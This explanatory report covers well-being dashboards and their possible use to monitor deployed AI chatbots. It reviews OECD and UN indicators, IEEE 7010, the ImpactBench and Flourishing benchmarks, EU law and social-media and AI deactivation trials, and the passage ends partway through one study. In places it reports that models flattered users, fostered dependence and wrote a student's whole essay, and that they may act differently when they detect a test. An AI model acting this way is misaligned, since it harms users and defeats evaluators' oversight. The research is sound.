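# Using a citizen-weighted well-being dashboard to monitor the effects of deployed AI systems

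## What are well-being dashboards, and what would one for AI systems look like?

A well-being dashboard is a set of statistics about different parts of life, such as health, income and friendship, which a government or international body publishes side by side without combining them. Each part of life is called a dimension, and each statistic is called an indicator. Life expectancy, for example, is a common indicator for health. *Beyond GDP* (Alkire, Evans and Foster, 2025), a background paper for the United Nations (UN), counts 59 indicators in ten dimensions in Britain's dashboard and 62 in twelve in New Zealand's. A composite index combines the indicators into one number, so somebody has to choose weights, the shares of the total that the dimensions receive.

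Dashboards of this kind describe countries, but they might also be used to track an artificial intelligence (AI) system after its release. A chatbot with millions of users may give some people free time and put others out of work, and a test of how well it answers questions would measure neither effect. The proposed dashboard would cover AI systems in public use, take its weights from the people those systems affect, and be revised regularly. Most of its parts already exist in national statistics and have been debated there.

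### Why statisticians looked beyond GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a given period. In 1934 Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) repeats this warning about GDP and adds that governments still watch it more closely than any other number.

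The best-known argument for measuring well-being as well as GDP came in 2009 from the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance and Social Progress, usually named after the economists who led it, Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. The commission started from the point that GDP can grow without well-being improving, as when most households gain nothing, people become less secure, or a country uses up its natural resources. This later happened in Northern America, where GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020 but healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic.

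ESDN's *The recommendations of the "Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi" Commission* lists the Commission's twelve recommendations. Five aim to improve economic measurement. Statisticians should look at households' income and consumption instead of production, consider these together with wealth, show how all three are distributed, and include activities outside the market. Five more deal with quality of life, which the Commission says depends on people's objective conditions and their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Surveys should also ask people how they judge their own lives and examine how the different dimensions of quality of life are related for each person. The remaining two concern sustainability.

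### One number or many

The Commission leaned towards dashboards, with reservations. Clerc, Gaini and Blanchet (2011), in *Recommendations of the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Report*, stress that it supplied guidelines for building a dashboard rather than a ready-made one. It criticised existing dashboards because the large ones mixed unlike things, most did not show causal links or which indicators mattered more, and they lacked the "powerful attraction of a single headline figure" that had made GDP a success. It criticised composite indices because their makers generally published the weights but seldom explained or defended the value judgements behind them.

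The Commission responded to the dilemma with Recommendation 9, which says that statistical offices should provide the information needed to aggregate across dimensions, so that different people can build different indices. The economist Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, calls this a rarely quoted part of the report and reprints the Commission's candidate indices. They include average life satisfaction, composites modelled on the UN's Human Development Index, the proportion of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative, and "equivalent income", which corrects income for shortfalls in health and other things according to people's own preferences. Some of these require data on all dimensions for the same person, which ordinary dashboards lack. Alkire and colleagues point out that such dashboards draw on separate surveys of separate populations, so they cannot show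 whether the people who are lonely are also poor.

Fleurbaey takes the argument further than the Commission did. An official with a dashboard may make a series of decisions that each improve one dimension and worsen another. If the decisions are consistent with each other, they imply a ranking that a formula can represent, so the official has already constructed an index in private. Fleurbaey argues that it is better to publish this index, together with a dashboard that shows why it changes. Because people disagree about what makes a life go well and how much priority the worst-off deserve, he wants several indices, one for each reasonable school of thought.

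The chairs of an expert group that followed up the Commission's work sound more sceptical in the OECD's *Twelve recommendations on the way ahead in measuring well-being*. They say that no single metric will ever be enough and that each country should base its dashboard on a national dialogue. Fleurbaey does not want a single metric either, so the two positions are closer than they seem. His argument applies only to decisions that trade one dimension against another. Someone who only wants to know whether loneliness is rising needs no formula, which will matter for the uses of a dashboard for AI.

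### How the Better Life Index works

Since 2011, the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has offered the Better Life Index, whose weights the public can choose. The OECD (2025) included an updated version in its new Well-being Data Monitor, a set of interactive dashboards with over 80 indicators. The index uses 24 of them, spread over 11 dimensions, which the OECD's *Reader's guide* to its report *How's Life? 2024* lists as follows.

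| Dimension | Headline indicators |
|---|---|
| Income and wealth | household income; income of the top fifth relative to the bottom fifth; household wealth |
| Work and job quality | employment rate; gender wage gap; long hours in paid work |
| Housing | affordability; overcrowding |
| Health | life expectancy; deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs |
| Knowledge and skills | mathematics score of 15-year-olds; students with low skills |
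| Environmental quality | air pollution; exposure to extreme temperatures |
| Subjective well-being | life satisfaction; people with more negative than positive feelings |
| Safety | homicides; gender gap in feeling safe |
| Work-life balance | time off; gender gap in total hours worked |
| Social connections | social interactions; lack of social support |
| Civic engagement | voter turnout; having no say in government |

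Eleven of the indicators are averages. The other thirteen measure some form of inequality, either a gap between groups or the share of people below a minimum.

Dollars, years and percentages do not add up, so the OECD begins with normalisation, which puts every indicator on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

normalised score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For something bad, such as homicides, it subtracts the result from 1. With made-up figures, if life expectancy ranged from 74 to 84 years, a country at 80 would score (80 − 74) / (84 − 74) = 0.6. The score of a dimension is the plain average of its two or three normalised indicators. For work and job quality, these are employment, the gender wage gap and long hours.

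Users come in at the next step. They rate each dimension from 0 ("not important") to 10 ("very important"), with 5 as the default, and the website turns the ratings into weights:

weight of a dimension = its rating / sum of all ratings

In the OECD's example, a user rates knowledge and skills 10 and leaves the other ten dimensions at 5. The ratings sum to 60, so knowledge and skills gets a weight of 10/60, about 16.7%, and each of the others gets 5/60, about 8.3%. The country's index is the sum of its dimension scores, each multiplied by that dimension's weight.

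Only the ratios between ratings affect the index, so a user who rates every dimension 10 gets the same index as one who leaves every rating at the default. Users cannot weight the indicators within a dimension, which share its weight equally. With all dimensions at the default, life expectancy has a weight of 1/22 (half of one eleventh) and the employment rate 1/33, only because health has two indicators and work has three. A dimension's stated weight may also differ considerably from its effective weight, which is how much the dimension contributes to differences in the index. If all countries scored nearly the same on safety, rating safety 10 would hardly change the ranking.

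The OECD also estimates the roughly 8% of values that are missing, and warns against comparing one edition of the index with another.

### The UN's dashboard in 2026

A smaller dashboard for all countries is under negotiation at the UN. In 2024 the member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2026 *Counting What Counts*, by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposed 31, close to half of them taken from the Sustainable Development Goals. They cover current well-being, equity, sustainability and what the group calls foundational principles (peace, human rights and respect for the planet). The group included only outcomes, meaning how people and the planet are doing, and left out things that help bring about good outcomes, such as technological capacity. It thought mixing the two would make the dashboard harder to interpret.

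Its members could not agree on a headline number. They sketched two options, one that adjusts household income for inequality and another that also lowers the figure where health, the environment or other dimensions fall short of a benchmark. Governments have not settled the matter since. A paper of 4 September, based on more than 160 submissions, recorded some support each for having no headline number, a few, or a single index. On 10 November the United Nations (2026) announced that talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, with the aim of reaching a General Assembly resolution.

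The expert group said that AI could bring much faster productivity growth, but also mass unemployment and new weapons, and called it "myopic" to judge the technology by its contribution to GDP alone. However, the group's indicators measure conditions in a country as a whole. If people grow lonelier as chatbots spread, the country's loneliness figure will get worse, but it won't show whether chatbots contributed.

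### A dashboard for AI systems

The dashboard would most naturally monitor a product as people use it, such as a particular chatbot assistant with its app and settings, rather than the model alone. Developers already run behaviour tests, which measure what a model does in set or simulated conversations. These tests can be quick and exact, but they describe only the model. The dashboard would instead use outcome measures, which describe how people's lives are going and come from the people themselves or from records. The UN group restricts its measures for countries to outcomes, and this dashboard would do the same for products.

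The people affected by an AI system are all those whose lives it changes, including those who never use it, such as a translator whose clients have switched to the chatbot, or perhaps a friend whom a user no longer calls. They are harder to count than a country's residents. National statistics have a similar gap. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP found that comprehensive indicators of how one country affects people in others are still lacking, and urged their development. An AI system's effects on non-users may be larger than those on users, and a survey that the developer sends to its own users would miss them.

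Some dimensions of the Better Life Index don't belong on such a dashboard, because a chatbot is unlikely to affect homicides or air pollution. Other dimensions fit but may need different indicators. Both OECD indicators for knowledge and skills are based on tests of students, so they would miss an office worker forgetting how to draft a contract. The Better Life Index also scores countries relative to one another, and a single product has no such set of peers. Whoever runs the dashboard therefore has to fix the two ends of each scale in advance, which implicitly weights the indicators. If the share of lonely people rises from 20% to 23%, for example, the score drops by 0.06 on a scale that runs from 0% to 50%, but by 0.10 on one that runs from 10% to 40%.

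Someone must then choose the weights. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP divides the methods into two groups. Data-driven methods derive weights from statistical patterns in the indicators, but leave the value judgements implicit. Normative methods set weights on ethical grounds, whether by convention (as with the equal weights of the Human Development Index), by deliberation among experts or the public, or from individuals' own preferences. The proposal for AI takes its weights from the affected people, so it relies on preferences, possibly with some deliberation. An obvious reason to prefer this is that a developer that chose its own weights could favour whatever its product is good at. But it is hard to find out how much people value one dimension against another. The UN group thought that usable estimates existed for health, but that nobody had yet derived weights for some other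 dimensions. The Better Life Index avoids the difficulty by letting each visitor choose their own weights. A monitor that needs one set of weights for everybody cannot do that, though it could follow Recommendation 9 and release the data in a form that lets others apply different weights.

A standing monitor measures at regular intervals and publishes the results whether or not they are welcome, which requires secure funding and a body independent of the developer. The chairs of the follow-up group asked for resources and independence on behalf of national statistical offices. The monitor also has to report quickly. The UN group wants annual figures at the least, yet several of its indicators now arrive two to four years late. That delay is tolerable for life expectancy, but a chatbot's effect on loneliness in 2026, if reported in 2029, would concern a product that no longer existed in that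 form.

### Three uses

How good a dashboard needs to be depends on how people use it. Informing the public is the least demanding use. Readers can compare indicators, apply their own weights and argue about the result, and a mistake does limited damage as long as the data are open to correction.

A regulator might also use the dashboard as an alarm, which requires a rule for what counts as a real change. The OECD, for example, describes a country as improving or deteriorating only if an indicator moves past a threshold, such as 0.2 points for average life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10, half a year for life expectancy, or one percentage point for employment. It considered the usual size of changes and the likely margin of error when setting these thresholds. When it tried another rule, based on how steadily an indicator moves regardless of how far, the two agreed for 75% of headline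 indicators for the OECD average, so for about a quarter the result depends on the rule. National averages are too coarse for an AI alarm. A product that cut life satisfaction by a full point among a tenth of the population would lower the average by only 0.1, too little to trigger the alarm. The alarm would therefore need separate figures for the affected groups, but because it only has to start an inquiry, it would not need a composite index or proof that the product was to blame.

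A dashboard that is adequate for informing readers could still be unfit for rewarding or penalising developers. Basing a fine, a public contract or a licence on the published figures requires attribution, that is, evidence that the system caused the change. It usually also requires an overall judgement, which depends on how the indicators are weighted, so Fleurbaey's argument for stating the weights openly applies here too. And it gives the developer a motive for indicator gaming, which means raising a published indicator without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. One possible defence is a held-out indicator, a measure of the same dimension that developers do not see in advance.

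### An invented example

The following case is invented, figures and all. A chatbot assistant affects three groups of people. Users make up 50% of them, workers whose tasks the assistant takes over 20%, and others, such as users' families, 30%. A monitor measures four dimensions and publishes these normalised scores for the affected people as a whole:

| Dimension | Start of year | End of year | Change |
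|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Skills | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Social connection | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Income security | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

This dashboard is easy to read, with one dimension up and three down. But it does not show that the assistant caused these changes, since a recession in the same year could also have made incomes less secure.

Whether the index rises or falls depends on the weights. With equal weights of 0.25, it falls from 0.60 to 0.5875. If people instead rate free time 10 and leave the other three dimensions at 5, as on the OECD's website, the weights become 0.4 for free time and 0.2 for each of the others, and the index rises from 0.58 to 0.59. The index rises whenever free time gets more than a third of the total weight and the other dimensions share the rest equally.

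The averages also don't show who gained and who lost. Income security fell by 0.05 overall. If the displaced workers, who are a fifth of the affected people, bore all of that loss, their score dropped by 0.25 and everyone else's stayed the same.

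## What already measures the effect of AI systems on people's well-being?

Several instruments each resemble the proposed dashboard in a different way. An engineering standard from 2020 describes nearly the whole procedure, but there is little evidence that anyone has applied it to a real product. A benchmark released in October 2026 has tens of thousands of results, all from conversations with simulated users. European law requires some companies to monitor for harm but largely lets them decide how to measure it.

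### IEEE 7010

The standard comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that writes technical standards. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write it, describe how it works in *IEEE 7010* and believe it is the first industry standard on AI and well-being. It is voluntary, and IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which is stricter than a guide but less strict than a full standard.

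IEEE 7010 divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (positive and negative feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each domain, it offers sample indicators drawn from established measures of well-being. An organisation that builds, buys or runs an AI system then carries out five activities.

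1. It analyses the system and asks people about it. Staff write down what the system does, who uses it (including people it was not meant for), who else it might affect, and what good or harm is likely. They then interview users and other affected people. For a school product, that means students, teachers, parents and administrators.
2. It builds a dashboard of indicators, recording where each one comes from, why it was chosen, which domain it belongs to and how it was adapted. Adaptation is often necessary because many well-being indicators describe whole countries.
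3. It collects data, first as a baseline and then repeatedly after people start using the system. It also collects data on similar people, for comparison.
4. It analyses the data and uses the results to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process, revising the indicators as it learns more.

Schiff and colleagues illustrate the second activity with a sample dashboard for autonomous vehicles rather than a real one, because the standard was new and they knew of no case where it had been used.

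As written, this is close to the proposed dashboard. It measures outcomes, includes people who never use the product, and is designed with the expectation that the indicators will change. The main difference is that the organisation is in charge. It chooses the indicators, collects the data, sets the timetable, and may keep the results to itself. It consults the people affected, but it doesn't ask them or anyone else to weigh one domain against another in any of the five activities.

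The standard also acknowledges that linking a change in well-being to a particular AI product is "conceptually and empirically challenging", but treats this as a reason to improve the assessments rather than abandon them. That is reasonable for a company trying to improve its product, because it can act on a suspicion, but a regulator would need stronger evidence to fine the company.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the standard since 2020. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the use of AI in restoring forests, but mainly to show how an assessment could work. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the standard, but a listing doesn't show that companies use it. IEEE now has an industry group to help put the standard into practice, which its developers had called for. The group's page, IEEE's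 *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, lists planned guides, recommended indicators and pilot projects, but no completed assessment. The standard remains active, according to IEEE (2020), though the working group behind it has no current projects. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without revision, so this one could lapse in 2030.

The forest paper suggests some reasons why companies might neglect such a standard. One is that responsibility is divided. Engineers look after product quality, managers look after revenue, and social scientists may advise without having any real say. Another is that there are too many tools to choose from. A 2019 review had already counted 106 tools and methods for responsible AI. More importantly for a dashboard, the paper also argues that many harms come from several AI systems acting together over time, so an assessment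 of one product may find nothing even when the combined effect is large.

### A shared monitor

In *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, Havrda and Rakova (2020) propose a shared system for monitoring and testing the effects of AI on well-being. They argue that measuring these effects takes more expertise, more money and a wider range of viewpoints than a typical developer has. Governments or non-profit bodies could help build the system and let companies use it free of charge. The OECD, IEEE or consumer organisations might support it because people trust them.

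Havrda and Rakova's running example is a fictional company that makes an AI assistant for parents. The assistant suggests games, texts to read aloud and online content for children. It could help disadvantaged families in particular, but it could also reduce the time parents spend with their children. The company therefore works with parents, nurseries, regulators and civil society groups to choose measures and regularly review them. To tell which changes the assistant caused, Havrda and Rakova want a control group, such as users who do not get a new feature or a similar region where the product is not yet available.

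Havrda and Rakova would give a company its results first, in confidence. This makes it easier for companies to join voluntarily, and a company has less reason to polish figures that nobody else sees. But a confidential monitor cannot inform the public, and a company that dislikes its results can leave. Havrda and Rakova also write that metrics "inherently lead to gaming" and want indicators to be one tool among several. They don't say who would set weights, and they leave trade-offs, such as safety against privacy, for later research.

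### How ImpactBench tests models

The largest set of results comes from ImpactBench, a benchmark by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents 809 metrics assembled from 26 benchmarks. Some came from experts who answered an open call, and others from published tests. An AI model drafted the metrics from this material, and the team's own experts revised them. Each metric describes one chatbot behaviour, with 460 covering desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 covering undesirable ones, such as flattering users excessively.

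For each of the 809 metrics, a model wrote three scenarios, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. This gave 4,854 conversations for each tested model and 48,540 for all ten. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user for up to six turns and tried to make the tested model fail. In one scenario, a learner must choose between a design course and a programming course. The simulated user keeps demanding a straight recommendation and may mention an approaching deadline, but the tested model should still invite the learner to weigh the options. GPT-5.6 Luna then read each conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred.

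The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The difference does not prove that avoiding harm is harder than doing good, because the two sets of metrics test different things. Some areas went much better than others:

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
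| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The low scores for learning come largely from models doing the work themselves. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay. In physical health, models gave useful information but often also offered a diagnosis or recommended medication without involving a doctor.

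### How far the scores can be trusted

The team asked 19 outside experts to check a sample of conversations covering 18 of the 809 metrics. The automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases compared. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.667. That is respectable, especially since the experts often disagreed with one another. On four metrics that several of them rated, two experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether a model had properly supported a user's learning, the area with the worst scores.

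The experts also assessed whether the example conversations were a fair test of each metric, answering yes in 20 of 33 assessments, no in three and unsure in ten. An unsuitable test can give misleading results even if the judge is reliable. No model passed any conversation on a group of seven metrics about models intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit those metrics before attributing the failures to the models.

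The ranking also calls for caution because the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten tested models, so it marked its own conversations. It came second overall, and repeating the judgements with a different judge would show whether marking itself affected the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 likewise played the user in conversations with itself.

### How the weights change the ranking

The main results count every conversation equally, which gives more weight to benchmarks with more metrics. Of the 349 metrics for undesirable behaviour, 109 come from a list of chatbot harms compiled at Stanford and 74 from KORA, a benchmark about risks to children. Together they account for 52% of the score for avoiding undesirable behaviour. The researchers therefore also calculated a version in which each of the 25 benchmarks with such metrics has a weight of 4%. This is down from 31% for the Stanford list and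 up from 0.3% for a benchmark with only one such metric.

The top five models for avoiding undesirable behaviour then change places:

| Model | Every conversation equal | Rank | Every benchmark equal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1 | 63.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 2 | 58.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 3 | 58.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 5 | 55.9% | 5 |

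GPT-5.6 Luna falls from second to fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 rises from fourth to second. When benchmarks are weighted equally, only 0.8 percentage points separate second place from fourth, and that gap may well be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra comes first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last of the ten under either weighting. The choice of weights therefore matters most when models are close, and a small lead in a published ranking may reflect little more than how many metrics each contributor supplied.

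Small differences in score can still produce different grades. The project's public website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, gives each model an "AI Nutrition Label" with grades for separate areas and one for overall impact. In an example that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- overall, with a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+, with 0.69. These scores match the share of all conversations that each model passed. If every benchmark counted equally and the rates for desirable and undesirable behaviour were then averaged, both models would score 65.4%, leaving no basis for different grades.

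Neither set of weights comes from the people affected. The website lets visitors compare models area by area and focus on what matters to them, much as the Better Life Index does for countries. But it has not surveyed teenagers' parents, for example, on how much avoiding flattery should count relative to giving good health information. Experts and affected communities have some influence on what the benchmark tests because they can propose new metrics. Oddly, though, the main scoring also gives more weight to anyone who contributes more metrics.

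### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents an older benchmark that handles weights differently. It tests models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Each model answers 1,229 questions, some with a correct answer and others calling for advice on a realistic situation. AI judges, told to act as experts in the dimensions, score the advice. They may score one answer on several dimensions, so advice about money can also count towards character or meaning. The best of the 28 models first tested scored 72 out of 100.

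Hilliard and colleagues combine the dimensions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root. A low score reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If a model scored 80 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh, its ordinary average would be 71 and its geometric mean 66. A developer can't easily make up for a very poor dimension by excelling at the others. All seven dimensions count equally in the formula, but an extra point on the weakest raises the overall score more than an extra point on any other.

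The choice of dimensions therefore matters. The first six come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and regards religious community as one path to flourishing, not as a principal component of it. Gloo, the company that directed the benchmark, added faith and spirituality as a seventh, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Faith was among the dimensions on which models did worst. In the example above, if the score of 20 were for faith, leaving that dimension out would raise the total from 66 to 80. Religious users might well want faith included and secular users might not, but users had no vote on the dimensions.

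ImpactBench has since adapted this benchmark as one of its 26 sources, taking from it 24 of the 460 metrics for desirable behaviour. The ten models passed those 24 metrics in 80.1% of conversations. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier 72, because the models, questions and scoring all differ. ImpactBench covers only the individuals who use AI, and Hilliard and colleagues likewise leave out job losses and other wider economic effects.

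### Monitors of use and harm

Other monitors follow what happens after a model's release. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published an Economic Index since 2025. It sorts samples of users' conversations with Claude by the kind of work and by whether people delegate a task or work on it with the model. This shows where AI is entering people's jobs, but not whether those people earn more, enjoy their work or still have a job a year later. Anthropic also chooses the categories and controls the data, which doesn't cover people who don't use Claude.

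The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which gathers news reports of harm from around the world. It can pick up harm to people who never used the system. But it depends on what journalists report, so a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is more likely to appear than a million people each losing a little skill. A rise in the number of incidents could mean more harm, more AI use or more press interest. The monitor also doesn't record benefits, which a well-being dashboard has to include.

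Neither monitor needs weights, because neither combines different parts of life into a single score. A dashboard could use both as early warnings. If the Economic Index showed translators' tasks moving to Claude, for example, the people running the dashboard could survey translators before the effects reached national statistics.

### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after they reach the market. Providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, mainly to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They could do this without measuring whether applicants are better or worse off. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because many people use it. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems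 from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. These duties cover large-scale harm, but again not the ordinary gains and losses in people's lives.

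The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to a dashboard because it explicitly mentions well-being. Very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the risks of their services at least once a year, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. They must also pay for independent audits and publish reports. But each company does its own assessment, and there is no common set of indicators, so readers can't easily compare platforms or years. The duty applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine, or if it is part of a service that already has that status.

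In *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing*, the foundation Carnegie UK urges governments across the UK to make collective well-being their main framework for governing AI (summarised by the NHS's TRFT Library & Knowledge Service, 2026). The report sets out principles and practical steps for high-impact systems, especially those that public bodies use or govern. Public bodies would be a sensible place to try a dashboard, since they could make monitoring a condition of buying a system and would not have to wait for a developer to volunteer.

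The foundation also publishes Life in the UK, an index of social, economic, environmental and democratic well-being. Social and economic well-being fell over the past year, while environmental and democratic well-being did not improve, according to Carnegie UK's *UK wellbeing falls as living standards decline and discrimination rises* (2026). Like the UN's indicators, these national figures cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes.

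### From behaviour to outcomes

Most of the instruments with results for particular models are behaviour tests, while most of the outcome measures describe whole populations. According to ImpactBench's website, most benchmarks measure "what models do, not what they do to us", but ImpactBench also measures what models do. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that passing a test of supporting users' agency does not show that a model makes anyone more autonomous.

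Researchers can run behaviour tests before a model's release, give every model the same scenarios, and be certain which model produced the behaviour. But a model that scores well may not have good effects on people's well-being.

The tests are deliberately difficult, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Suppose that model A encourages emotional dependence in 40% of test conversations and model B in 20%, but that situations like those in the test make up 1 in 1,000 of A's real conversations and 10 in 1,000 of B's, because B's app sends reminders to lonely users. A would then encourage dependence in 0.4 of every 1,000 conversations and B in 2, five times as many, even though B did better on the test. ImpactBench tested models without the apps, memory and other features of a finished product, any of which could change the result.

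Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and developers can train them on published criteria. A six-turn conversation is too short to show a skill fading or a friendship weakening over a year. Conversation tests also cannot include people who never talk to the chatbot.

People may also disagree with a test's standard of what is good for them. If an office worker asks for a finished report and gets one, ImpactBench's learning metrics may count that as a failure, even though the worker may be glad of the free evening. Whether the exchange was good for them depends on how they weigh free time against skill and on how much skill they lose. Only the worker can set those weights, but finding out how much skill they lose requires measuring it.

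The proposed dashboard would show only outcomes, so behaviour tests would not belong on it, but they could appear beside it as early warnings. How much attention these warnings deserve depends on whether people who use low-scoring models fare worse, and finding that out requires trials that measure outcomes in people.

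## Can well-being indicators show what an AI system caused?

To find out whether a particular chatbot has made people lonelier, researchers need a counterfactual, which is an estimate of how the same people would have fared without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers look for a comparison group that resembles the users in everything except access to the chatbot, which a national average doesn't provide.

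### Why a national average is not enough

A small effect on a minority of people is hard to see in a national average. Suppose that 10% of adults use a chatbot and that it makes them lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and a shift of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of the population past about 4% of people. If nobody else changes, the national average moves by a tenth of that, or 0.01 standard deviations.

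A standard formula gives the number of people needed to detect a difference between two groups, or between two surveys of different people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group or survey, and d is the difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

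To detect the shift of 0.01, a statistical office would need to survey about 157,000 people before the chatbot's release and another 157,000 afterwards. A trial that randomly assigns users to keep or lose the chatbot compares users directly, so d is 0.1 and each group needs only about 1,570 people. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d, so an effect one tenth the size requires a hundred times as many people. The table also shows the sample sizes for an effect of 0.06, about what a large experiment found for Facebook.

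| Share of adults who use the product | People per survey if users shift by 0.1 | People per survey if users shift by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 157,000 | 436,000 |
| 25% | 25,100 | 69,800 |
| 50% | 6,280 | 17,400 |
| 100% | 1,570 | 4,360 |

Surveying the same people twice reduces the number of people needed, because it removes lasting differences between people from the comparison. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, detecting the 0.01 shift takes about 47,000 people in each wave instead of 157,000. With the same correlation, a trial that adjusts for starting scores needs about 800 people per group instead of 1,570.

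But even a survey of the entire population would not separate the chatbot's effects from those of everything else that happened in the meantime. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers paid people to stay off either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The comparison groups, who stayed off for only the first week, felt 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse at the end than at the start, probably because of the election. People who stayed off Facebook for all six weeks did 0.060 standard deviations better than their comparison group. Without that group, the researchers would have seen only that people felt slightly worse after giving up Facebook.

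Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem either, since people choose whether to use a product. If lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, users could be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots helped. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data and got results "biased in unpredictable directions" relative to the experiment, which makes even a rough correction difficult.

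Another difficulty is that one person may use several AI systems, such as one chatbot at work, another at home, and a third in a search engine. If their well-being changes, a national figure cannot show how much of the change each developer's system caused.

### Taking the product away

Random assignment deals with self-selection because chance alone decides who is in which group, and with outside events, such as an election, because they affect both groups. When people already use a product, the practical way to do this is to pay a randomly chosen group of them to stop.

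Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They randomly chose 27% to stay off it for six weeks for $150, while the rest stayed off for one week for $25. Because the comparison group also took a paid break, expectations or uneven dropout are less likely to have produced the result. The well-being index measured how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

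Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. For comparison, a review of 419 trials found an average effect of 0.27 for psychological interventions such as mindfulness. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' threshold after they adjusted for the 61 outcomes in the wider study. They also found an improvement of 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but they had not planned that comparison.

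Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one product while its rivals remained available. If two chatbots were equally harmful, taking one away might have no effect because users would switch to the other. A regulator deciding whether to penalise one developer needs this product-level effect, but testing whether chatbots in general make people lonelier requires taking all of them away.

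Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to doing that in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks rather than company, and randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants and detected messages that participants sent to ChatGPT from any device.

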